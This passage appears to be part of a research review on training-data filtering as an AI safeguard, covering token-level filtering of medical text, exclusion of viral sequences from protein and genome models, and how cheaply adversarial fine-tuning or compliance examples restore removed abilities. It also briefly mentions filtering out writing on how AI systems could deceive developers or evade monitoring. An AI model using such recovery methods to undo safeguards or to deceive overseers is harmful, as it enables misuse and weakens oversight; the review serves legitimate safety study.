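O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They sent both models harmful requests and had GPT-4o score the answers for compliance and usefulness. Without any attack, the filtered model scored 0.00 and the unfiltered one 0.16, so filtering helped in normal use. But when the prompt included examples of compliance, the filtered model scored 0.85 and the unfiltered one 0.67. After full fine-tuning on harmful answers, the filtered model scored 0.56 and the unfiltered one 0.55.

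These results look very different from those for biology, where filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep out precise knowledge but not propensities, such as a tendency to insult people or agree to harmful requests.

An attacker has to supply more information to give a model missing knowledge than to make it comply with requests. A few examples can teach a model to comply, because it can already write helpful answers and only has to do so for a new kind of request. But it can't learn from those examples which mutation changed the behaviour of a particular virus, because there are many possible answers and general skill with language doesn't favour the right one. The attacker would have to provide that fact and every other one the task required.

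The distinction between knowledge and propensities fits the results, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation, and their comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The biology models were four times as large and had no instruction tuning, and the researchers tested them with exam questions instead of harmful requests. A better test would remove toxic text and hazardous biology from the same corpus, train models of the same size and attack them in the same way. Lee and colleagues provide some further support. They trained models of up to 500 million parameters on filtered data and, according to O'Brien and colleagues, also found them hard to tamper with.

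Many harmful requests involve both knowledge and a propensity. A filtered model might comply with a request for weapon-making instructions but invent the details. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers about how AI systems could deceive or sabotage their developers, in the hope of making models both less capable of such behaviour and less prone to it. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, this filtering is more likely to keep out specific knowledge, such as how a particular monitoring system works, than to prevent a general tendency to deceive, which a model could learn from any novel that depicts lying.

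## Filtering single tokens, and what classifier errors cost

A document filter has to keep or discard each text as a whole, although many texts mix subjects. An article about growing vegetables indoors may mention *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. The filter can keep that sentence out of the training data only by removing the whole article, including the information about farming.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead. GPT-2 had picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages, which gave them reason to think that short passages matter. Their models were too small to know anything dangerous, so they chose medicine as the forget domain and treated biology as the closest part of the retain domain. Medicine included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not epidemiology,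 psychology or non-medical genetics.

They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter would therefore remove as much non-medical text as medical text, and still leave medical phrases in the documents it kept.

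### Loss masking and token removal

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering a token. Loss masking leaves the token in the text but stops the model from learning to predict it. If mᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, the training loss becomes

L(θ) = −Σ mᵢ · log f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a text says that a nurse had to insert the catheter before breakfast, and the classifier marks "insert the catheter". The model isn't trained to predict those three words, but it still receives them as input when it predicts "before breakfast", so it may learn something about catheters.

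Token removal also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the original token never appears in the model's input. This leaves gaps in the text, which can make the harmless parts harder to follow.

### Labels from a sparse autoencoder

To train a token classifier, a developer needs labelled tokens, which are much scarcer than labelled documents. Rathi and Radford made theirs with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They used an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 features. One Claude model described each feature, and another judged which descriptions were medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.

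They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above the mean). They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, and repeated this until nothing changed. This let them mark whole phrases instead of isolated keywords.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens. Whether "virus" refers to medicine or computers can depend on the words after it as well as those before, so the classifier combined two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used for their filter.

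A developer filtering a more specialised subject might not find an autoencoder with suitable features, so Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents. The resulting filters were only slightly worse. In another test, they trained a token classifier on the error-prone labels of a much weaker one, and it outperformed the weaker classifier. A document classifier trained in the same way did worse than the one that supplied its labels.

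### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filter by varying how much text each removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and training a 521-million-parameter model each time. For the same increase in medical loss, token filtering caused a smaller increase in biology loss.

They also measured compute slowdown, which is how many times more training compute a filtered model used than an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the forget domain. If the filtered model used compute C_f, and an unfiltered model would reach the same medical loss with compute C_b, then

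slowdown = C_f / C_b

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so training compute grew roughly with the square of model size. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model about as well as one with 22 million. Since 22 million is below the range of sizes they describe, the exact figure of 7,000 may depend on how they extended the curve for unfiltered models.

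A large slowdown can correspond to a fairly modest difference in loss. If an unfiltered model's loss falls in proportion to C^(−α), a filtered model with q times the loss has a slowdown of q^(1/α). If α is 0.1, for example, doubling the loss would mean a 1,024-fold slowdown.

Filtering also works better when it starts early in training. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

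### Exams, health questions and refusals

Loss is an imperfect measure here because masking changes it directly. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and on MedQA-USMLE, which resembles the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

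The difference between the filters was clearer when the models wrote their own answers to common health questions and Claude Sonnet 4 judged them. Document filtering made the answers somewhat worse. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers at least tenfold, and one passage in the paper gives a drop of up to twentyfold. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the loss-masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A model like this is unlikely to be medically useful, but it will give bad medical advice unless the developer trains it not to answer.

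Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the task poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

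This seems to conflict with the studies in which filtering out toxic text made safety training less effective. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained without medical text only has to detect that a question contains words absent from its training data. Most of the words in toxic text also appear in harmless text, so a model trained without toxic text can't recognise an insult as easily.

If they are right, token filtering should help a model refuse a whole field but not make finer distinctions. Another test supports this. Small token-filtered models were almost as good as unfiltered ones at telling medical text from other text, but much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss one and refuse the other couldn't rely on this method.

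### Restoring the medical knowledge

Rathi and Radford also attacked their models by fine-tuning them on PubMed articles, and measured how much text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce meaningless internal activity in response to forbidden text.

At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering withstood 1.5 times as many tokens of adversarial fine-tuning as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many. Before the attack, RMU looked like the strongest method, with a medical loss three times that of token removal, but most of the difference disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

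Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also found that token filtering takes more further training to undo than document filtering. Their models with about 1 billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens of PubMed text to undo document filtering and 0.23 million to undo token filtering, a ratio of about 2.2. Rathi and Radford's figures imply a ratio of nearly 9 at 1.8 billion parameters. The two studies used different training methods and removed different amounts of text, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the ratios is due to model size.

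In both studies, the attack takes far less training than a slowdown of 7,000 might suggest. Slowdown measures how little medicine a model learns from the filtered corpus, but an attacker can train it on text that is entirely about medicine. Even 0.23 million tokens, perhaps a few dozen research papers, is only about 0.001% of the model's pretraining tokens.

But a model can match the unfiltered model's loss on research papers without matching its knowledge, because part of the loss comes from the papers' style and common vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly. When O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with questions, the models still fell short after 305 million tokens.

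### How much gets past the filter

Suppose a corpus has 500 billion tokens and 0.1% of them, or 500 million, are unwanted. A filter with 95% recall misses 25 million of these. The table shows how much unwanted text remains at different levels of recall, assuming that unwanted documents are 1,000 tokens long and that the filter misses all topics equally.

| Recall | Unwanted tokens left | Unwanted documents left | Copies left of a fact stated in 1,000 documents |
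|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 million | 25,000 | 50 |
| 99% | 5 million | 5,000 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 million | 500 | 1 |

Precision depends on how rare the unwanted text is. If b is the unwanted share of the corpus, R is the recall and F is the share of harmless text that the filter removes by mistake, then

precision = R·b / (R·b + F·(1 − b))

With 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the filter removes 475 million unwanted tokens and about 5 billion harmless ones, so its precision (the share of removed tokens that are unwanted) is under 9%. If 10% of the corpus were unwanted, the same filter would have a precision of 91%. Medicine makes up roughly 10% of FineWeb-Edu, so a classifier that does well on medicine could have much lower precision on a rare subject such as weapons biology.

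Losing 5 billion harmless tokens from a corpus of 500 billion may not matter much if the mistakes are spread evenly, but they are more likely to fall on subjects related to the filtered material. If biology made up 2% of the corpus and all the mistakes fell there, the filter would remove half of the biology text.

Developers can raise recall by lowering the classifier's threshold, but it then makes more mistakes like these. Rathi and Radford found that this can work, because a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some text on every other subject. Larger models could learn the other subjects from the remaining text, although strict filtering still made the models worse at everything.

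The damage from classifier errors may grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text and suggests that training without any filter may eventually work better when compute is plentiful and data are scarce. A developer who has already used most of the available text would then find it harder to replace what a strict filter removes.

### How many documents teach a fact

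Whether 25,000 leftover documents are too many depends on how much a model can learn from them. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of missed text by randomly flipping some of their classifier's medical and non-medical labels. The classifier already disagreed with 11% of the autoencoder's labels, and flipping one label in ten would raise this to about 19%. The first few extra errors weakened the filter a lot, and further errors made less and less difference. Improving a classifier that is already good may therefore be worthwhile. Gradient routing, which tries to confine a capability to one part of the model, is another possible solution and may depend less on perfect labels.

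Random errors may also do less harm than the errors real classifiers make. Suppose a filter misses 5% of the text about a field. If the misses are scattered at random, each fact becomes about 20 times rarer in the training data. But if the missed text is everything written about one technique, perhaps because the classifier fails to recognize its jargon, that technique appears as often as it would have without a filter.

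*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* reports how accuracy on ordinary trivia questions varied with the number of related pretraining documents. For a question such as where Dante was born, the researchers counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest model they tested, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000. These counts overstate how often the model saw each fact, because only a third of the documents the researchers checked contained enough information to answer the question.

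The same researchers then deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents. On questions with only a few, it did about as badly as the original model, so those few documents had taught the original very little.

Experiments with invented facts make it possible to count exactly how often a model sees each fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 360-million-parameter models rose quickly over the first 300 exposures to a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. If 25,000 leftover documents contained one fact each and covered 1,000 facts evenly, a model would see each fact 25 times per pass through the data, which is probably enough to learn some of them but not most. With 500 leftover documents, it would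 see only half of the facts, once each per pass.

A raw count may not be the right measure, though. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and found that a model learned almost none of them unless they made up a large enough share of the mixture. When biographies were 20% of the training text, a 70-million-parameter model saw each one about 3,000 times and still remembered almost nothing. It began to learn them when their share rose above about 30%.

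Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model can lower its total loss more by using its weights for common patterns in web text than for facts that rarely come up. They derive a threshold frequency below which a model of size M won't learn a fact:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where α is the rate at which the loss on web text falls with model size. This is good news for a developer filtering a small model, since the filter doesn't have to find every document to keep a fact below the threshold. But the threshold falls quickly as models grow. In their experiments the exponent was about 1.15, so a model 10 times larger could learn facts that were 14 times rarer.

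Suppose 95% recall is just enough to keep a field's facts below the threshold for one model. If the same relationship holds, a model 10 times larger would need a filter with about 99.65% recall, and one 100 times larger would need about 99.98%. Gu and colleagues note that real text contains facts of varying difficulty, so the threshold would probably be less sharp than with the biographies they used.

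### Whether filtering works on larger models

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with every increase in scale they tried, while Gu and colleagues' results suggest that it should become harder. Both can be true, because Rathi and Radford measured effectiveness by compute slowdown, which compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one and doesn't measure how much the filtered model knows.

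Rathi and Radford found that the medical loss of filtered models also falls with compute, but more slowly. If it falls as C^(−β), with β smaller than the exponent α for unfiltered models, the slowdown grows as C^(1−β/α), and the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss grows as C^(β/α). For example, if β is half of α, a developer who uses 100 times more compute gets 10 times the slowdown, but the filtered model also matches the medical ability of an unfiltered model trained with 10 times more compute than before. The risk of misuse depends on what a model can do, so it can grow even while the slowdown grows.

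These curves might also bend at larger sizes. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn dangerous skills from the few samples that get past a filter, making filtering less effective again beyond some size. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence for this concern. Models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed to see facts far less often than a 1-billion-parameter model did before representing them in a simple, consistent way. But the comparison involves only three models, and the paper draws no firm conclusion from it.

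Larger models may improve only slowly on the rarest facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose with the logarithm of model size. Extending this trend, the paper estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer such questions well. Newer models learn more from the same text, so this 2022 estimate probably overstates the size they would need and gives developers who rely on a filter too much reassurance.

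No published experiment settles whether larger models that learn more efficiently will need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues tested their biology filter at only one size, 6.9 billion. Maiwald and colleagues have studied scale in protein models, but those learn from a different kind of data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the question as unresolved.

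Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would be useful even if large models could partly make up for the missing data. A model that lacks a field's basic knowledge would have to work through a dangerous request at length before answering, giving the developer's monitoring system more text in which to detect misuse. This would help only in a closed deployment.

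## Filtering biological sequence data

Rathi and Radford's classifier had to judge from context whether a word such as "virus" was medical. Data for biological AI models are easier to sort because researchers usually record which organism a protein or stretch of DNA came from. Developers of these models also have fewer alternatives to filtering. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models can't infer a user's intent or refuse a request. Developers also typically release them with open weights.

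### What a sequence model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. A protein language model such as ESM-2 learns to predict hidden letters in a string from the rest. A genome language model such as Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, which is written with only four letters.

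Natural selection removes most mutations that break a protein, so the sequences found in nature show which changes a protein can tolerate. A model that predicts hidden letters well can therefore estimate the effect of a mutation without any laboratory measurements. If a is the natural amino acid at some position and b is the mutant, the estimate is

s = log p(b | rest of the protein) − log p(a | rest of the protein)

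A very low score suggests that the mutation damages the protein. Scoring viral mutations this way could help vaccine designers anticipate new variants, but it could also help someone design a more dangerous one.

### Sorting by taxonomy

A taxonomic label gives an organism's place in a tree of species, genera and families. A developer can use these labels to remove all viral sequences, without needing a classifier or a threshold.

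The labels still need some correction. Maiwald and colleagues used them to find proteins from pathogens on government control lists. Nine of the listed groups had no automatic match, one match was wrong, and three hantaviruses that cause disease in people had no record of a human host. A label also gives a sequence's origin but not its function. Their database had 434,907 entries labelled as viral, and a search for similar proteins found 1.9 million more labelled as coming from other organisms.

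### The exclusions in Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi. They included the genomes of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They wanted to keep the open model from spreading the ability to design viruses that cause disease in people.

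The developers of ESM3-open, the downloadable version of a protein model called ESM3, filtered the model's training data to remove sequences unique to viruses, as well as viral and non-viral sequences on the US government's list of select agents and toxins. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, they also stopped the model from following prompts about viruses and toxins and filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes protein functions.

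Both exclusions weakened the models on the excluded subjects. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3-open did noticeably worse on virus-related tests, and that Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. When users prompted Evo 2 for the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*.

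Filtering leaves gaps even if the model isn't trained further. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study in which testers often got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins. Their prompts contained partial information about each protein, so the study doesn't show that the model could have produced the proteins unaided.

### Training Evo 2 on the missing viruses

Anyone who has the missing genomes can use them to train Evo 2 further. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) did this with the 7-billion-parameter version and 110 genomes of viruses that harm people. They trained another copy on bacteriophages as a control, and withheld some details of their methods to avoid aiding misuse.

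The experiment measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. Guessing at random among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4. On 12 viral genomes that none of the models had trained on, the median perplexity was 3.83 for the original Evo 2, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses. The difference between the two copies was not statistically significant. On the 110 genomes used for training, perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16, so most of what the model learned was probably specific to those genomes.

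Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape the immune system. None of the models had trained on this virus. Each model's score was how often it ranked a randomly chosen escape mutation above another mutation, so guessing gives 0.5. The original Evo 2 and the control did no better than guessing, while the copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8.

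Someone who only wanted to predict immune escape would therefore do better with the existing tool. Other researchers have also trained general models on viruses, such as the one in *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, because virologists need them. But a retrained Evo 2 might be useful for many tasks that Black and colleagues didn't test, including generating new sequences. They also had to cut the amount of DNA the model could read at once from a million letters to 4,096, which may have made it less capable.

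No published version of Evo 2 was trained with the excluded genomes, so it is hard to say how much of the filter's effect this training undid. If an unfiltered Evo 2 would score 0.6 on immune escape, the training undid almost all of it, but most of the filter's effect would remain if that score were 0.8. The filter might also have little to do with the original model's weakness, since a general model may be bad at this task whatever its training data.

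*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also tested Evo 2 and lacks the same comparison. It found that excluded knowledge sometimes returned quickly with further training, for example when the model had to generalise between species of the same genus. Even before that training, the model's internal activity contained some useful information about viruses.

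### Filtered and unfiltered twins

In work that the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues provided the missing comparison between filtered and unfiltered protein models. They trained 23 models from scratch with the ESM-2 architecture, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, so a filtered model differed from its unfiltered counterpart only in which proteins its training data included.

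The unfiltered corpus had nearly 50 million proteins. The narrowest filter removed virus families with members that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the corpus. The second removed families that infect any eukaryote (0.26%), and the third removed all viruses (0.88%). The widest also removed non-viral proteins that resembled viral ones, bringing the total removed to 4.8%. At the largest model size, the researchers trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two widest filters.

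They gave the models three tests:

- Predicting hidden amino acids. The score is the average loss in natural-log units, so guessing among 20 amino acids gives about 3.0.
- Predicting the effects of mutations. The score is the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and the ranking measured in a laboratory, averaged over 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on others.
- Predicting which amino acids touch when the protein folds, although they are far apart in the chain. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the language model's internal activity and measured how many of its top predictions were right.

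The table shows how much the filter for all viruses changed the scores on viral proteins.

| Parameters | Increase in loss | Change in mutation correlation | Change in contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
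| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

An increase of 0.173 in the loss means the filtered model typically assigned about 16% less probability to the correct amino acid. The changes in mutation correlation were statistically significant only for the two largest models. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any size, mutation prediction stayed about the same, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models.

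The filter's effect grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, mutation correlation rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. Larger filtered models were therefore better at predicting viral mutations than smaller filtered models, but further behind their unfiltered counterparts. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern for medical text.

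Widening the filter had a moderate effect. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised the viral loss only 1.6 times as much. The benefit of also removing similar non-viral proteins more than doubled between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, so a wide filter may matter more for larger models.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of model size and filter. Their significance tests show that the differences are consistent across proteins, but not that another training run would give the same result. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why the gap in viral loss grew with every increase in model size. They also trained for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training ended, so they may have underestimated the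 filter's effect.

### Most of the loss was in one family

The averages hide large differences between viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model, Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in viral loss, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation prediction got worse. Its correlation fell by an average of 0.342 over six experiments, which accounts for slightly over half of the total drop:

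(6 × 0.342) / (31 × 0.124) ≈ 0.53

A filter can only remove ability that the model would otherwise have had, and the unfiltered models were much better at retroviruses than at any other viral family. Filtering also tended to reduce performance more on families that the unfiltered models predicted well.

The filter's effect therefore doesn't match the danger of the viruses. At 650 million parameters, it raised the loss by 0.361 on proteins from human-infecting families that were not on the control lists, but by only 0.070 on listed pathogens other than influenza A and 0.008 on influenza A. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins, so filtering might weaken a better architecture more on the listed pathogens. The results also come from a single architecture, and Maiwald and colleagues warn that they may not apply to models that look up related proteins when making a prediction. Such a model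 might not need to have trained on viral proteins if a user supplied them.

None of the three tests measures harm. A better mutation correlation can't be converted into a known increase in someone's chance of making a dangerous virus, because no benchmark yet connects the two.

### Restoring the loss for under $80

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. They counted a model as recovered when its average score reached that of its unfiltered counterpart. Models of every size recovered at predicting both hidden amino acids and mutations. The most expensive recovery, for hidden amino acids at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. This is similar to their estimate for reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Mutation prediction recovered with less than a third as much computation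 as the most expensive case, although some individual experiments still fell short.

The $79 figure is for the group on which the model took longest to recover, bacteriophages and viruses that the database doesn't classify further. At 650 million parameters, the model recovered its ability on the listed pathogens with roughly a third as much computation. This isn't very reassuring about the filter, though part of the reason is that the filter had removed little of the model's ability on those proteins.

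Recovery also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, by less than a tenth as much as it improved them on viral proteins. When later fine-tuned on laboratory measurements, a recovered model performed almost exactly like its counterpart trained on unfiltered data.

These costs don't include finding and preparing the data. For proteins, this omission is small because most of the relevant sequences are public. An attacker also needs to know how to fine-tune a model, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI coding agents could help people undo safeguards such as data filtering. It concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it.

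### Do larger models need a larger share of the data?

Larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover. They learned faster from each step, but they also had a larger gap to close. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that a larger model needs fine-tuning data equal to a larger share of its original training text to recover. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in language models.

The two studies differ in how much training data they gave larger models. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount, so this share rises whenever a larger model needs more tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text. Suppose a model 10 times larger needs 5 times as many tokens to recover. The share is then 5 times larger if the amount of training data stays fixed, but half as large if that amount also grows tenfold. Both trends could therefore be correct, although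 differences between proteins and text may also contribute to the contrast.

The trend in proteins is also less certain at the largest size. For the slowest group of viruses, recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations) at 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. The larger model needs 4.1 times as many operations per token, and dividing its range by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which includes the smaller model's whole range. The number of tokens needed for recovery clearly rose between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but it may not have risen after that.

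The total cost matters more to an attacker than the share. Maiwald and colleagues suggest this cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but it was trivial at the sizes they tested.

### Controlling the data at the source

If anyone with the right data can easily restore the capabilities that filtering removed, another option is to restrict access to the data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from each kind of data.

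| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with access logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
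| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approved uses in a secure environment |
| 4 | What makes variants more dangerous than known strains, for families that could cause human pandemics | Screening before access to a secure environment |

In the secure environments, researchers would send their code to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. They couldn't export the weights of models trained there on the most hazardous data. An independent US board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data are a good point of control because producing them takes money and expertise, while computing power and code are widely available. If the data needed for adversarial fine-tuning were hard to get, developers might also have less reason to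 worry about releasing open models.

The proposal lifts restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because sharing it quickly can save lives. A blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), considers how the levels would have worked early in that outbreak. The exemption would help only after officials recognised the outbreak as significant, and researchers may need the data before then.

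The experiments by Maiwald and colleagues provide some support for controlling data. When they removed only certain viral families from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families and didn't easily compensate by generalising from other viruses. An attacker who couldn't get data on a particular family might therefore have trouble restoring a model's ability to handle it.

But the proposal covers only newly created data, and the experiments used public sequences, so the controls would not have prevented any of the recoveries the researchers measured. They could matter more for viruses that nobody has sequenced yet and for future laboratory measurements.

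Bloomfield and colleagues place the strictest controls on data that link sequences to traits such as transmissibility, because they expect these traits to be hard to predict from sequences alone. They acknowledge that some models already use only sequences to predict how well viruses function, and that the control levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from less sensitive data.

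One of the protein experiments shows that unrestricted data can partly replace restricted data. Maiwald and colleagues took the 3-billion-parameter model with the widest filter and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its mutation correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of 16 viral experiments, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The filtered model still performed worse than an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning, but it improved at predicting viral mutations without training on any proteins labelled as viral.

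## Knowledge worked out from what remains

Maiwald and colleagues' most heavily filtered protein model got better at predicting viral mutations after training on measurements of other proteins. A language model can likewise output information that none of its training documents contains. It may combine scattered hints during training, or reason to an answer when asked a question. A user may also assemble the dangerous information from several harmless answers, even if the model never outputs it.

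### GPT-2's French

When OpenAI built the training corpus for GPT-2, it removed non-English web pages. A language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes (0.025%). At the time, researchers who trained translation systems on untranslated text typically used about 500 times as much French.

GPT-2 could nevertheless translate a little. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones, it got 11.5 from French into English, while the best system trained without translated examples got 33.5. From English into French it got only 5, slightly worse than translating each word separately. It probably did better into English because it could already write English and only had to recognise the French. Its skill in English, the retain domain, partly made up for the shortage of text in French, the forget domain.

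If the unfiltered corpus had contained 500 times as much French as the filtered one, OpenAI's page filter would have removed 99.8% of it and still left enough for GPT-2 to learn from. But GPT-2 learned from the fragments of French that remained, rather than working out the language from English alone, so a more thorough filter could have removed what it learned from.

### The unnamed city

Filtering is harder when no single document contains the fact. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about where known cities lie relative to a place called "City 50337". One statement gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. The place was Paris, but none of the statements identified it as Paris.

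A hidden city's distance from Sydney places it on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from another city usually narrows this to two points, where the circles cross, and a third distance shows which is right. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't guess the answer from a close neighbour. They also added noise to the distances so they wouldn't match figures the model had memorised. They hid five cities this way, with 5,045 training examples for each.

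They then asked about the place without putting any distances in the prompt or letting the model write out its reasoning. On average across ten fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. When it had to choose a typical food of the place from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a 57% probability.

The researchers describe all their tests in the same general form. A hidden fact z determines both the training documents D and the right answers to a set of questions Q, which look nothing like the documents. The model is trained only on D and tested only on Q, so it can do well on Q only by working out z. The table shows their results for GPT-3.5.

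| Hidden fact | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The city behind a made-up name | Distances and directions to faraway cities | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| How biased a coin is | Single coin tosses | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models leaned the right way between a 70% and an 80% chance of heads |
| The function behind a random name | Single inputs and outputs | Defined most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complex ones |
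| Which two unnamed functions produced the data | Three inputs and outputs at a time | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| The values of variables that are each 0 or 1 | Whether sums of several variables are odd or even | Gave the correct values an average probability of 80% |

The coin test shows how much evidence a model can combine. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, but each training example gave the result of only one toss.

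Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed with the cities, the coins and the variables. The fine-tuned models therefore probably worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling examples and reasoning from them when asked.

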